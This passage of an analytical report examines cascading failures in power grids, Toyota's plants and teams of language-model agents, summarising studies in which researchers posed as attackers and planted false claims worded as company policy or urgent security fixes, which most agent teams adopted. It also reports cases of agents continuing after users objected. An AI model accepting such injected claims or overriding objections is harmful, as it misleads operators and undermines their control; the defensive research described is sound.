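Data centres have uninterruptible power supplies to keep their computers running through such dips. In the common design, a battery briefly takes over the load and returns it to the grid once the voltage recovers. Some data centres also count the dips, and typically switch their whole load to backup power after three within one minute. The load then stays on backup power until a person reconnects it to the grid. The third counted dip came 15.9 seconds after the arrester failed. About 1,260 MW of load left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours.

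The grid withstood the disconnection well. Its frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and settled again in about four minutes. The voltage peaked at 7 per cent above normal, and operators brought it down by disconnecting capacitor banks, which raise voltage. The data centres later reconnected without significant problems, although NERC warns that an uncontrolled return of so much load could disturb the grid.

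This was largely a common-cause failure, because the data centres measured the same dips and applied similar rules rather than passing a fault to one another. It does not fit that description completely, because their equipment varied and some load disconnected for other reasons. For example, backup systems that use a flywheel and a diesel engine usually need a person to switch them back even after a single dip.

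It is also debatable whether the data centres made a faulty decision. Their counting rule protected the computers, as intended, but each dip lasted less than a tenth of a second, so spending hours on backup power was a poor response to the state of the grid. The line's reconnection control was not defective either. The problem came from how the timing of the two rules interacted. If the control had waited just over a minute before its second round of attempts, a counter with a one-minute window would have dropped the first two dips from its count.

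Investigators could not have found this cause from the grid's recordings alone. The recordings timed the dips to the millisecond, but the customers' controls had disconnected the load, not the utility's equipment. NERC learned about the counting rule by talking to data-centre owners. The owners had little reason to raise the matter because, as Power Magazine points out, a data centre's own event log does not show the effects on the grid as a problem. NERC published its explanation on 8 January 2025, six months after the event.

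The review advised grid companies to require models of how large loads behave, to study how much load a fault could remove, and to account for this when setting reconnection times. It did not make any of this compulsory. PJM reports a similar loss of about 1,500 MW in February 2025, which Energy Connects puts at 1,800 MW.

A much larger incident followed on 22 July 2026, again after a fault on a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia. According to Dominion's preliminary findings, 2,970 MW of data-centre load left the grid at once. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to leave. This was a cascade in the strict sense, because the first group of data centres created the disturbance that the next group reacted to. These losses total more than the net fall of about 3,800 MW that PJM observed, and PJM's account does not explain the difference.

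Six days before that event, the US energy regulator had ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for such loads, with the first set due by the end of 2026. PJM does not expect the requirements for staying connected through voltage disturbances until 2027, about three years after the event that exposed the problem.

### The blackout in Spain and Portugal, April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the association of European grid operators on its official investigation, calls it the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

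Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without doing useful work. A generator that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it. Many Spanish wind and solar plants followed a simple local rule, a fixed power factor, which keeps reactive power in constant proportion to the plant's output:

Q = kP

Under the formula Q = kP, a plant absorbs reactive power (Q) in a fixed proportion (k) to its output (P). If k is 0.2, a plant producing 100 MW absorbs 20 Mvar. If its output falls to 50 MW, it absorbs only 10 Mvar, and the local voltage rises. The formula does not include voltage, so the plant does nothing to correct the rise.

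Generators also have overvoltage protection, which disconnects ("trips") them when the voltage at a measuring point passes a threshold. The two rules together can form a loop. When a generator that was absorbing reactive power trips, the absorption stops, the voltage rises, and other generators come closer to their own thresholds.

In the half hour before the blackout, power, voltage and frequency swung back and forth from 12:03 to 12:08 and again from 12:19 to 12:22. According to Modern Power Systems, which summarises the investigators' factual report of October 2025, grid operators reduced exports to France, connected more lines in southern Spain and changed the operating mode of a direct-current link. These measures damped the swings but raised the voltage.

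At 12:32 the voltage on the main 400 kV network was still below 420 kV. According to Power Magazine, large renewable plants then cut their output by about 500 MW and, because their power factor was fixed, also absorbed less reactive power.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Small wind and solar generators lose 208 MW; net demand in local grids rises by about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and cuts off 355 MW |
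| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz trip, 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip, 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the European grid |
| 12:33:20 to 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to Morocco and France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France trips and the system collapses |

The collapse came 27 seconds after the Granada transformer tripped. Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the full blackout five seconds later. When the transformer tripped, its 400 kV side was at an unremarkable 417.9 kV. The protection had reacted to the voltage on the 220 kV side, where the generators were connected, so the main network's voltage would have given little warning.

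Spain had shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage by absorbing reactive power, but operators had to switch them by hand and had disconnected some during the earlier swings, when the voltage was low. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to add the rest. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review and had an interest in how people judged the grid operator. The count is still credible because EPRI, a US research institute, adapted its list of actions from the official factual report.

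The automatic defence plans did not help either. They disconnected customers to stop the frequency from falling, which is the right response to a power shortage. But lightly loaded lines raise the voltage, so disconnecting customers can make an overvoltage worse.

Spain lost all 25,638 MW of its demand, and Portugal lost all 5,900 MW. About 60 million people live in the affected area, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. France lost only about 7 MW of demand, and one of its nuclear plants tripped.

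ENTSO-E (2025) reports that restoration began through a line from France, live again at 12:44, and the connection to Morocco, live at 13:04, while several Spanish hydroelectric plants restarted without help from the grid. Portugal's two plants with this ability succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26, after failed attempts. Full restoration took about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

The blackout clearly shows propagation through energy flows. Each group of trips changed the physical conditions for the remaining generators, and the deviation grew with every round, as in a loop with a spectral radius above 1. A linear model would still describe it badly, because a generator stays connected up to its threshold and then disconnects entirely, rather than passing on a fixed fraction of a disturbance. Common causes also contributed. Many plants shared the fixed-power-factor rule, and many had protection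 settings that broke the applicable requirements or did not suit the system. Spain also allowed up to 435 kV on its main network, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, which left little room between the highest permitted voltage and the level at which generators tripped.

According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the expert panel began its investigation on 12 May 2025 and published its factual report on 3 October and its final report on 20 March 2026. The panel had 49 members and over 300 gigabytes of data, but some of the most important records did not exist. According to the final report, as quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026), the panel could not identify why some generators had tripped before the blackout, because their owners had no fault recordings. The clocks on different recorders also did not agree closely enough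 to put all the events in order.

The behavior of small rooftop installations was even harder to reconstruct because local grid companies had no production data for generators below 1 MW. pv magazine reports that the panel relied partly on totals that two inverter manufacturers supplied voluntarily.

Because data is missing, it is unclear whether high voltage caused the first of the Badajoz trips. A grid instrument recorded 435.4 kV when the trip occurred, which looks high enough for the protection to act. But these instruments calculate each value over a short window, and according to the factual report, the reading may already have included a voltage rise caused by the trip. A recording from the plant's own relay would probably have settled the question.

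The panel's conclusion that several factors combined is therefore well supported, but the exact chain from one generator to the next is less certain. The panel's recommendations include voltage control by more generators, better protection settings and defence plans that can handle fast voltage changes. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) reports that the Spanish government has already taken several measures.

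### Toyota's assembly plants, August 2023

Toyota's failure began in a database on Sunday 27 August 2023, during regular maintenance of the servers that process parts orders. Accumulated data was deleted and reorganised, the servers ran out of disk space, and the system stopped. The backup ran on the same system and failed in the same way.

Toyota dates the malfunction itself to Monday and does not explain the interval. Some plants stopped from the first shift on Tuesday. Toyota announced at the time that all 28 lines at its 14 Japanese assembly plants were idle by that evening. These plants made about a third of the company's global output, according to a Reuters calculation that RTÉ reported.

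Engineers moved the data to a larger server on Tuesday, and production resumed on Wednesday. The plan was to start 25 lines at 12 plants in the morning and the other two plants from the second shift.

Toyota's backup illustrates the extreme case of the beta-factor model, in which every cause that stops the main system also stops the backup. β is then 1, and both fail together as often as the main system would fail alone. Toyota's two systems presumably differed in some respects, and the backup might well have survived a broken power supply, but it had no protection against a full disk.

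After the servers stopped, Toyota could not order components, so the failure reached the plants through the flow of materials. This did not require a fault in any machine on the assembly lines. The incident only loosely matches the earlier examples in this respect, because one central system stopped supplying all the plants at once, rather than a shortage moving from plant to plant and changing size on the way. It is also doubtful that any automatic controller made a wrong choice. The closest thing to a faulty decision was starting the maintenance job without enough free space, and the company does not say whether a person or a script started it.

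Toyota explained the cause on 6 September, nine days after the malfunction, according to Industrial Automation India's *When lack of disk space shut down Toyota factories* (2023). It had reproduced the failure to confirm the diagnosis, and it promised to review its maintenance procedures. In its statement, Toyota did not say whether the backup now runs on a separate system, which would matter more than the review. The account is plausible and unflattering to Toyota, but nobody outside the company appears to have checked it.

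Toyota's diagnosis took days, while those in Virginia and Spain took months. Toyota's failure was simpler, and the company published only a few paragraphs about it, while the Iberian panel produced 472 pages. But Toyota also owned the servers, the records and the plants, so its engineers could reproduce the failure without asking anyone for data. Investigators of the two grid incidents had to request data from many companies, some of which had never recorded it.

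Hino, a Toyota subsidiary, reported system problems on the same Tuesday and halted four lines at two plants, according to Transport Topics' *Toyota to Resume Japan Plants After Rare System Malfunction*. This may have been the same failure as Toyota's, but the article does not establish a link.

### What follows for estimates of AI risk

Learned controllers could fail together in the same physical ways. A reinforcement-learning agent that disconnects its plant after three voltage dips has the same effect on the grid as a hand-written counter that does the same. The incidents do not, however, provide a failure rate for AI agents or show whether such agents have already spread a faulty decision from one plant to another. They are also poor evidence about how agents can mislead each other through false bids in a negotiation or wrong shared estimates, because the official accounts describe neither.

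Estimating the failure rate requires counting the failures and the plants where they could have happened. Both counts are hard to obtain because few plants are publicly known to let learned agents control equipment, and failures may go uncounted if records are missing. Investigators in Spain could not explain why some fairly simple devices tripped, because records were missing. If a learned controller had caused one of those trips, the missing records could have hidden that too.

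A short calculation shows how little a clean record would prove. Suppose that ten independent plants each run learned controllers for a year, and that nobody reports a failure that spread to another plant. If the true probability of such a failure is p per plant and year, the probability of seeing none is

(1 − p)¹⁰

If a plant has a probability p of a failure each year, the chance of ten years of operation without one is (1 − p)^10, which is 5 per cent when p is 26 per cent. Ten years without a reported failure would therefore rule out, at the 95 per cent confidence level, only risks above about one failure in four years per plant. If half of all failures went unreported, the limit would rise to 52 per cent a year. Lowering it to 1 per cent a year with complete reporting would require about 300 years of combined operation across the plants without a failure.

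Even these figures are based on the assumption that the plants are independent. Ten plants that run the same vendor's controller provide less evidence than ten with different controllers, because they could all share one hidden defect.

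## How errors spread among language-model agents

None of the incidents in Virginia, Spain or Japan involved agents that misled one another. Evidence on how language-model agents do this comes from experiments, mostly on office tasks such as data analysis and question answering. The results seem to conflict. In one study, entire teams of agents came to accept a single false statement. In another, an answer contained fewer errors as it passed from agent to agent.

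### From one agent's output to another's premise

A language-model agent bases its output on the text it receives, including instructions, messages from other agents, retrieved documents and tool results. That text does not reliably indicate which statements are measurements and which are guesses.

Suppose a maintenance agent in the cylinder-head plant reads in a log that a new spindle for Machine 2 has arrived. It tells the scheduling agent that Machine 2 has a new spindle, although the part is still in its box. The scheduling agent assigns the heaviest cuts to Machine 2 and saves the note "Machine 2: new spindle" to the agents' shared memory. A week later, a quality agent investigating rough surfaces finds the note, rules out the spindle and blames the castings.

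Summaries can make such a claim look more certain than it was. If the maintenance agent had written "probably installed", an agent that condenses sixty messages into five lines for the next shift might drop the word "probably". Three agents' outputs would then agree about the spindle because of one misread log entry.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, distinguish factuality errors, which contradict the facts, from faithfulness errors, which contradict or go beyond the evidence an agent received. The spindle claim is an error of both kinds. They also point out that agents reword a claim as they pass it on, which makes its path hard to trace later.

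### A model of false consensus

Xie and colleagues follow one false claim through a team of n agents. An agent has adopted the claim if its output implies the claim or if its conclusion would not hold without it. The scheduling agent has therefore adopted the spindle claim even if it never mentions a spindle. An agent that repeats the claim only to reject it has not adopted it.

Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim by round t. The error coverage S(t) is the average of these probabilities:

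S(t) = (s₁(t) + s₂(t) + … + sₙ(t)) / n

The team reaches a false consensus when S(t) stays above a chosen threshold τ for a set number of rounds.

From one round to the next, the probability changes as follows:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

The product runs over every agent j whose output agent i reads. β is the probability that reading one agent's false output leads agent i to adopt the claim, and δ is the rate at which agents drop the claim, for example after checking it. The bracketed expression is the probability that at least one of the outputs agent i reads leads it to adopt the claim.

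In a test with five agents that all read one another, the best-fitting values were β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. If one agent starts with the claim, the formula gives a rise in coverage from 20 per cent to 49, 78 and 92 per cent after one, two and three rounds. Coverage rises quickly, although a single exposure fails almost two times out of three, because each agent soon has several sources for the same claim.

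While few agents have adopted the claim, the model is nearly linear, and the claim spreads if

βρ(A) > δ

Here A records which agents read which others, and ρ(A) is its spectral radius, which determined whether deviations grew in the ring of three plants. For five agents that all read one another, ρ(A) is 4, so βρ(A) is 1.48, far above 0.025.

The condition gives the wrong answer for a one-way chain. The spectral radius is zero, as in the chain of four plants, so the claim should die out. In the same series of tests, however, coverage along a chain of five agents reached 92 per cent because each agent passed the claim to the next before it could fade. An engineer who relied on the spectral radius would approve a common type of workflow that lets errors through. Xie and colleagues describe the condition as a heuristic for early analysis and do not offer it as a calibrated predictor of risk.

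The evidence for the model as a whole is also limited. The tests traced a random codeword through five rounds, with 20 trials for each team structure. The fit used two adjustable parameters and only four points on each curve. Copying a codeword is also different from accepting a false claim. The model's typical error was 3 to 7 percentage points for codewords, but about 17 points when Xie and colleagues fitted it to records of planted false claims.

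### How far a planted claim travelled

Xie and colleagues then tested six popular software frameworks for building teams of agents. The agents worked in a chain in two frameworks, reported to a central supervisor (a star) in two, and shared one conversation (a mesh) in the other two. The researchers gave the first agent, in its standing instructions, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They measured how many of the team's three or four agents adopted it.

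In five of the frameworks, every agent did so in every run. In the sixth, LangChain, the average was 89 per cent. The teams' reviewing agents did not reliably stop the claim.

The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the notice had the authority of an instruction and the agents had no obvious reason to doubt it. A new employee would probably have passed it on too. But plants depend on many such facts, such as which tool a machine is holding or which recipe is current.

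The starting point of an error made a large difference in the star-shaped teams:

| Framework | Agents affected if the error starts at the supervisor | Agents affected if it starts at a worker |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |

A supervisor can stop most errors from below, but its own errors reach everyone.

Xie and colleagues also claim that errors become harder to correct over time. When they intervened at step 2, 4 or 6, the agents had already accumulated 1.0, 2.9 or 3.9 rounds of contaminated work, respectively. This measure grows with delay almost by definition, and although it shows that late corrections leave more to clean up, it doesn't show that they are more likely to fail.

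In further tests, the experimenters posed as attackers and inserted a false claim through an ordinary message. A plainly worded claim rarely reached the final product. The main exception was the MetaGPT framework on mathematical tasks, where the claim reached the final product in 46.7 per cent of runs. A claim presented as company policy did so in 85 to 100 per cent of runs in every framework except CrewAI, where it did so in 32 to 52 per cent. Presenting the claim as an urgent security fix worked almost as well.

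Apparent authority therefore mattered more than the content of the claim. In a plant, a false reading from a registered machine has that authority without an attacker's help, because it arrives in the correct format from a trusted sender.

### Filtering claims between agents

To contain such errors, Xie and colleagues propose a filter on the messages between agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims:

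1. Claims that follow from the confirmed record pass.
2. Claims that contradict it go back to the sender, together with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite the message.
3. For all other claims, the response depends on the setting. The light setting forwards them with a warning label, the balanced setting verifies those from influential agents such as supervisors, and the strict setting verifies them all.

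The filter limits the number of rewrites to prevent endless disputes between two agents. The same procedure can reconstruct a claim's path from old message logs.

The comparison covered three alternatives: agents that reviewed their own messages before sending them, a guardrail program called AGrail that judged whole messages, and a guard that checked which agent could act next. The results below are averages over three frameworks, three kinds of task and three ways of wording the false claim.

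| Method | Final result free of the false claim | Final result free of it and usable | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 92 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 99 |
| Routing guard | 76% | 16% | 65 |
| Claim filter, light | 89% | 88% | 150 |
| Claim filter, balanced | 93% | 91% | 180 |
| Claim filter, strict | 94% | 93% | 218 |

AGrail and the routing guard kept out most false claims but seldom left a usable result. Removing individual claims preserved far more of the work. Some results were worse than the averages, however. With LangGraph and a claim worded as company policy, the light filter succeeded in only 58.3 per cent of runs.

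The filter had to block false claims to be effective. When the experimenters let it detect the claims but not block them, only 3.1 per cent of runs ended without the false claim, compared with 2.2 per cent without any filter. A plant that logs suspicious messages but still acts on them should expect little protection.

The filter may also mainly delay the spread rather than stop it. In one mesh-shaped team, the light setting reduced β from 0.26 to 0.05, and final coverage fell from 76 to 17 per cent. But the fitted δ was zero, so βρ(A) was still above δ. If the model is right, the claim would have kept spreading in a longer task.

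In a factory, the strict filter may be fast enough for planning a shift but too slow for controlling a valve. It took 218 seconds per usable result, compared with about 41 seconds for an unprotected run. The filter also needs a reliable source to check claims against. Xie and colleagues built a knowledge base for their tasks, but checking a claim about Machine 2's spindle would require an up-to-date maintenance record or a look inside the machine.

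### Chains in which errors shrank

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general subjects, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the question and all earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer. Software split every answer into single claims, compared them with reference facts and combined the result with a language model's judgement to give a hallucination score between 0 and 1, where lower is better.

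In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. In the two-agent chains, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345. Jamshidi and colleagues also tracked what happened to individual claims at each hand-off:

| Outcome | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Weakened | 19.4% |
| Error kept | 21.3% |
| Error made worse | 7.3% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
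| True claim distorted or needlessly removed | 3.8% |
| Changed in meaning | 1.6% |

Corrections and deletions were both common, but deletions can lower the hallucination score without making an answer more informative. Factual accuracy, which the study measured separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769 along the three-agent chains. A single agent that looked up documents before answering had a worse hallucination score (0.352) than the chain but higher accuracy (0.815).

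The order of the models probably explains part of the improvement. LLaMA-3-70B's average score over all its answers was 0.272413, exactly the average final score of the three-agent chains. GPT-5.3's average was exactly midway between the first-agent scores of the two chain lengths. This suggests that GPT-5.3, which had the worst average score, always went first in the main experiment, and that LLaMA, which had the best, always went last in the three-agent chains.

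Comparing six orderings of the agents gives a better idea of what the chain itself contributed. GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338 when it went last, compared with about 0.418 when it went first. Seeing other agents' answers seemed to help, but the gain was little more than half of the headline improvement.

The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Xie and colleagues | Jamshidi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
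| Source of the error | One planted claim | The models' own mistakes |
| Subject | Facts specific to a task | General knowledge |
| Team structure | Chain, star and mesh | Chain |
| Job of later agents | Do their own part of a project | Update the same answer |
| Measure | Share of agents that adopt one claim | Average error across all claims in an answer |

Team structure alone cannot explain the disagreement, because the planted claim also spread through Xie's chains. The difference in measures explains much more of it. Suppose an answer contains ten claims, four of them false, and later agents delete three of the false ones. The share of false claims falls from four in ten to one in seven. But if every agent kept the remaining false claim, that claim's coverage is 100 per cent. The same team can therefore show attenuation by one measure and a false consensus by the other.

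The subject of a claim also matters, because a model can check a claim about photosynthesis against what it learned in training, but it can't check whether Machine 2's new spindle is still in its box that way. Most messages in a plant concern such local facts, so Xie's experiments are probably the better guide to industrial control, even though they plant the error as an authoritative instruction, which makes it unusually likely to spread. Jamshidi and colleagues' experimental design lists chains with planted errors, but they report no results for those chains. Such results would have made the comparison much more direct.

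### Agents in charge of a simulated factory

In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents control of simulated machines. Most of the team work at Siemens, which sells factory automation. They modelled a small demonstration line with six modules around a hexagonal conveyor belt. The line places wooden blocks on a plate, inspects the result, and delivers or recycles it. In skill-based manufacturing, each module offers a few commands, or skills, such as "insert block" or "move plate".

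The study compared three architectures. In the orchestrator version, a central agent ran the conveyor and gave tasks to six module agents. In the peer-to-peer version, the module agents passed plates and messages directly to one another. In the monolithic version, one agent controlled everything. Every agent used the same open model, Gemma 4. Before each decision, the agent received a current snapshot of the factory, and software hid commands that were physically impossible at that moment.

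Each architecture faced nine tasks, ten times each. All three completed the five simplest tasks in every run. The greatest differences came from three silent faults, in which no machine raised an alarm:

| | Orchestrator | Peer-to-peer | Monolithic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assembly module holds only defective blocks | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| Assembly module reports success but places no block | 70% | 100% | 100% |
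| Conveyor reports success but the plate does not move | 100% | 50% | 40% |
| Average success over all nine tasks | 87% | 93% | 93% |
| Average time per task (seconds) | 279 | 353 | 163 |

With ten runs per task, the gap between 20 and 100 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance, but the one between 90 and 100 per cent could easily be.

The older factory simulations had not tested machines that report false information as true. In the case of the missing blocks, the agents often recovered without a programmed rule for doing so. They did this by comparing the assembly module's report with the inspection result and moving the work to a second module.

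The failures had different causes. With the defective blocks, the orchestrator kept sending the plate between assembly and inspection without trying the other assembly module. Köhle and colleagues report that these loops lasted 1,050 seconds on average before the run timed out. The orchestrator handled the conveyor fault because it saw the whole transport route and could send the plate the other way. In the peer-to-peer version, the diagnosis had to pass through several agents, none of which could replan the whole route. The monolithic agent had all the information but often got stuck repeating the same moves.

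The snapshots also helped the monolithic agent, whose success on the conveyor fault fell from 40 to 20 per cent without them. But the snapshots came from the simulator, which had the exact position of every plate, so whenever the conveyor falsely reported success, the agent also received correct information that contradicted the report. The experiment does not show how agents would cope if a frozen sensor made the snapshot itself wrong. It also left out sensor noise and realistic network delays.

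The agents' slow response limits what they could control. The simplest order took 71 to 196 seconds, or very roughly 4 to 11 seconds per command. This may be fast enough to route plates, but a PLC that controls pressure usually has to react within a fraction of a second.

### Programs for a simulated plant

Köhle and colleagues suggest avoiding the delay by having a language model write the control program in advance, testing it in a simulation and asking an engineer to approve it. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models write such programs.

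PLCWorld contains 100 simulated tasks in motion control and material handling, with 473 combinations of task and operating conditions. The simulator runs a control program one PLC cycle at a time, moves the simulated equipment accordingly and feeds the new sensor readings back to the program. This catches errors that are hard to see in the code. In one example, a program closes a gripper, waits a fixed time and raises the lift. If the gripper takes slightly longer than usual to close, the lift rises without the workpiece.

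Kim and colleagues count task success and safety violations separately. A program succeeds if the plant reaches the required state by the deadline and in the right order. It commits a violation if it breaks a rule at any point, for example by moving equipment without the required interlock. A program can therefore finish its job unsafely, or fail safely. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, one of six models tested, were as follows:

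| Difficulty | Motion control: success | Motion control: violations | Material handling: success | Material handling: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73% | 2% | 98% | 0% |
| Medium | 76% | 7% | 93% | 2% |
| Hard | 16% | 65% | 28% | 32% |

The programs did worst on hard tasks, which involve independent jobs that share equipment and so require the kind of coordination that multi-agent systems are meant to provide. The other models showed a similar drop. Among the GPT-5.5 cases that passed a preliminary check of the program's format and signal connections, 37 per cent still ended in a task failure, a safety violation or both.

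These results show that a program can look acceptable and still fail once it has to respond to moving equipment. But they concern fixed programs, so they cannot show how agents would mislead or correct one another while a plant is running. Kim and colleagues have not compared their simulated equipment with measurements from real machines. A real plant's safety systems might prevent some of the violations from causing harm, and newer models may do better.

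### Why more agents need not mean more checks

One possible remedy is to have another agent check the first one's work. In PLCWorld, four workflows that added retrieval, checking or verification steps to GPT-5.5 brought no consistent improvement. On hard motion-control tasks, GPT-5.5 alone succeeded in 23 per cent of cases in the matching comparison, and the four workflows in 0 to 12.5 per cent. On hard material-handling tasks, one workflow, AutoPLC, did slightly better than GPT-5.5 alone (31 against 29 per cent). The original versions of the workflows might do better, because Kim and colleagues adapted them to their benchmark and limited their resources.

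A check can miss an error when it relies on the same wrong assumption as the program it tests. In one case, a workflow called Agents4PLC wrote both a program to hand a workpiece to a receiver and the properties the program had to satisfy. Both were based on the assumption that the receiver would confirm receipt before the gripper let go, but in the simulated plant the receiver could confirm only afterward. The program passed its checks and then waited forever for the confirmation.

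*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, describes two general reasons for such failures. Monoculture collapse occurs when agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs, much like the common-cause failure of two boilers with identical controllers. Conformity bias occurs when agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently. The report's other four failure modes are the spread of unreliable behaviour through a network, misunderstandings between agents, wrong assumptions about what other agents know, and individual goals that lead to a poor collective result. All six can occur even when one organisation controls every agent. The report offers them as categories for analysing risk and does not establish how often each occurs.

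Extra reviewers catch fewer additional errors when they share a model, much as redundant controllers add less protection when a single cause can make them all fail. If each reviewer misses 20 per cent of errors, three that share a model and read the same text may all miss nearly the same 20 per cent, whereas three independent reviewers would all miss only 0.8 per cent. Conformity can have a similar effect even when reviewers use different models. If a second reviewer sees that the first has approved a plan and then misses 60 per cent of the errors the first missed, instead of 20, the two together miss 12 per cent of errors rather than 4.

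Reviewers should conform less if they judge a plan before seeing one another's opinions, but this doesn't prevent errors they share because they use the same model. Catching those errors requires a different model or different evidence. Different evidence may be enough. In the simulated factory, all the agents used Gemma 4, yet they often noticed the missing blocks because the inspection module examined the plate instead of relying on the assembly module's report.

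## Why spreading failures raise the need for explanations, and where explanations fall short

The inspection module in the simulated factory checked a report directly, but an operator in a control room may not be able to, because the machine that made the faulty decision may be in another building or belong to another company. Explanations could make up for this lack of access if people have time to read them and some way to tell good ones from bad.

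### From a distant symptom to its cause

In the earlier steam-network example, one plant's frozen meter misleads the agents of all four plants, and the boiler makes far too much steam. The boiler's operator sees high pressure but finds nothing wrong with the boiler.

The operator can lower the pressure by turning the boiler down by hand, but it will rise again as soon as automatic control resumes because the agents' shared estimate is still too high. The operator could instead shut down the whole network while engineers test the meters. If each test takes an hour, finding the frozen meter takes about 2.5 hours on average, and the four plants together lose ten hours of production. A log showing that one meter has sent the same number since Tuesday would lead the engineers to it in minutes.

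The general argument for explanations has the same steps:

1. Damage can appear far from the decision that caused it.
2. Repairing the damage leaves the cause active.
3. Stopping everything is costly and does not identify the cause.
4. Someone must therefore be able to trace the decision and understand it well enough to correct it.

The blackout in Spain and Toyota's full disk both caused damage far from where the trouble began. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study by Barrak in which agents planned, carried out and reviewed a task. A flawed initial plan was the largest single predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 cases of trouble between people and AI agents, including 152 in which an error went unnoticed until it had affected later actions or other people. Both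 results concern general-purpose agents, so the proportions may differ in industrial plants.

Stopping disrupts production much more in some cases than in others. A packing line may restart within minutes, while Toyota's stoppage halted assembly across Japan. Where stopping is safe and causes little disruption, operators have little need for a quick explanation because they can stop first and look for the cause afterwards.

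The argument also supports good records more strongly than it supports tools that explain a model's internals. To find the frozen meter, engineers need to know what each agent received and when, not how a neural network weighted its inputs. The weighting becomes important when the inputs were correct and the decision was still wrong, as with the two boiler controllers whose training had not included freezing feedwater. Engineers could then use the record to rule out the sensors, but they would still have to find out which conditions make the controller fail.

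### Four uses and the people who need them

People can use an explanation to approve an action, intervene in one, restart safely or assign accountability. These uses come at different times and need different information.

In the power-grid case in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025), an AI system recommends a change to the network, along with its predicted effect and a confidence level. Before the change is made, the dispatcher can accept it, ask for an explanation or look for another solution. An explanation is useful here if it helps the dispatcher reject bad recommendations as well as accept good ones.

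An operator who intervenes while a problem is developing needs a working control as much as an explanation. In *OperAItor* (2026), a study of language-model agents that run a simulated chemical process, acknowledging an alarm neither changes the process nor releases a protective interlock, so an operator may read and acknowledge every alarm without fixing the problem. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* reports 42 cases in which people recognised a problem but failed to regain control. In 25 of them, the agent carried on or made matters worse after the user objected.

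A safe restart requires evidence that the cause of the failure is gone. If both boiler valves opened too far on a freezing morning, replacing them would not make the boilers safe to restart on the next freezing morning. An engineer who knows that cold feedwater triggered the decision to open the valves can preheat the water or leave the valves under manual control until the weather changes.

Accountability requires knowing who or what made each decision, who approved it and what they could have known. A log entry such as "approved by operator, 10:14" can lead investigators to blame the wrong person if the screen gave no sign of the problem, so the record should include what the operator saw. Software cannot yet reliably identify the responsible agent on its own; the best method in *Who Broke the System?* (2026) does so only a little over half the time.

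| Who | Their decision | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Approve, override or wait | What is wrong now, where it probably started, how long is left, which actions are available |
| Engineer | Repair and restart | Inputs, software version and settings; the conditions under which the decision would recur |
| Neighbouring plant | Keep relying on a delivery or a shared value, or change plans | Which promises or values are doubtful, since when, and when a correction will come |
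| Investigator | Establish cause and responsibility | A complete sequence with matching clocks, including approvals and missing data |

The neighbouring plant needs the least detail. An engine plant waiting for cylinder heads needs only an early warning that the lot will be late. It has no use for the milling agent's formula, which the supplier may not want to share.

Current tools serve these people unevenly. The survey *Explainable AI in Manufacturing and Industrial Cyber–Physical Systems* finds that most explanations rank the inputs that influenced a prediction, and that the usual methods are weak at giving actionable advice in real time. Jha (2021), in *An Overview on the Explainability of Cyber-Physical Systems*, reaches a similar conclusion and adds that explanations often leave out physical surroundings, such as weather or vibration. A boiler operator learns little from a chart that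 ranks feedwater temperature first unless it also shows that the water is colder than anything in the training data.

### Cascades that outrun the reader

Many failures spread faster than anyone can read. An explanation can change the outcome only if

t(notice) + t(read) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(spread)

where t(spread) is the time left before the damage reaches the next machine or plant. At a typical reading speed of four words a second, a 60-word explanation takes 15 seconds. In Spain, the grid collapsed 27 seconds after the transformer near Granada tripped. Even an instant and perfect explanation would have left operators 12 seconds to notice it, choose a response and switch equipment by hand.

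| Event | Time | Can a person read an explanation first? |
|---|---|---|
| Protection relays and breakers clear a line fault (Virginia) | 0.04 to 0.07 seconds | No |
| A PLC corrects a pressure | Usually a fraction of a second | No |
| Machine agents collect bids (drilling example) | 2 seconds | No |
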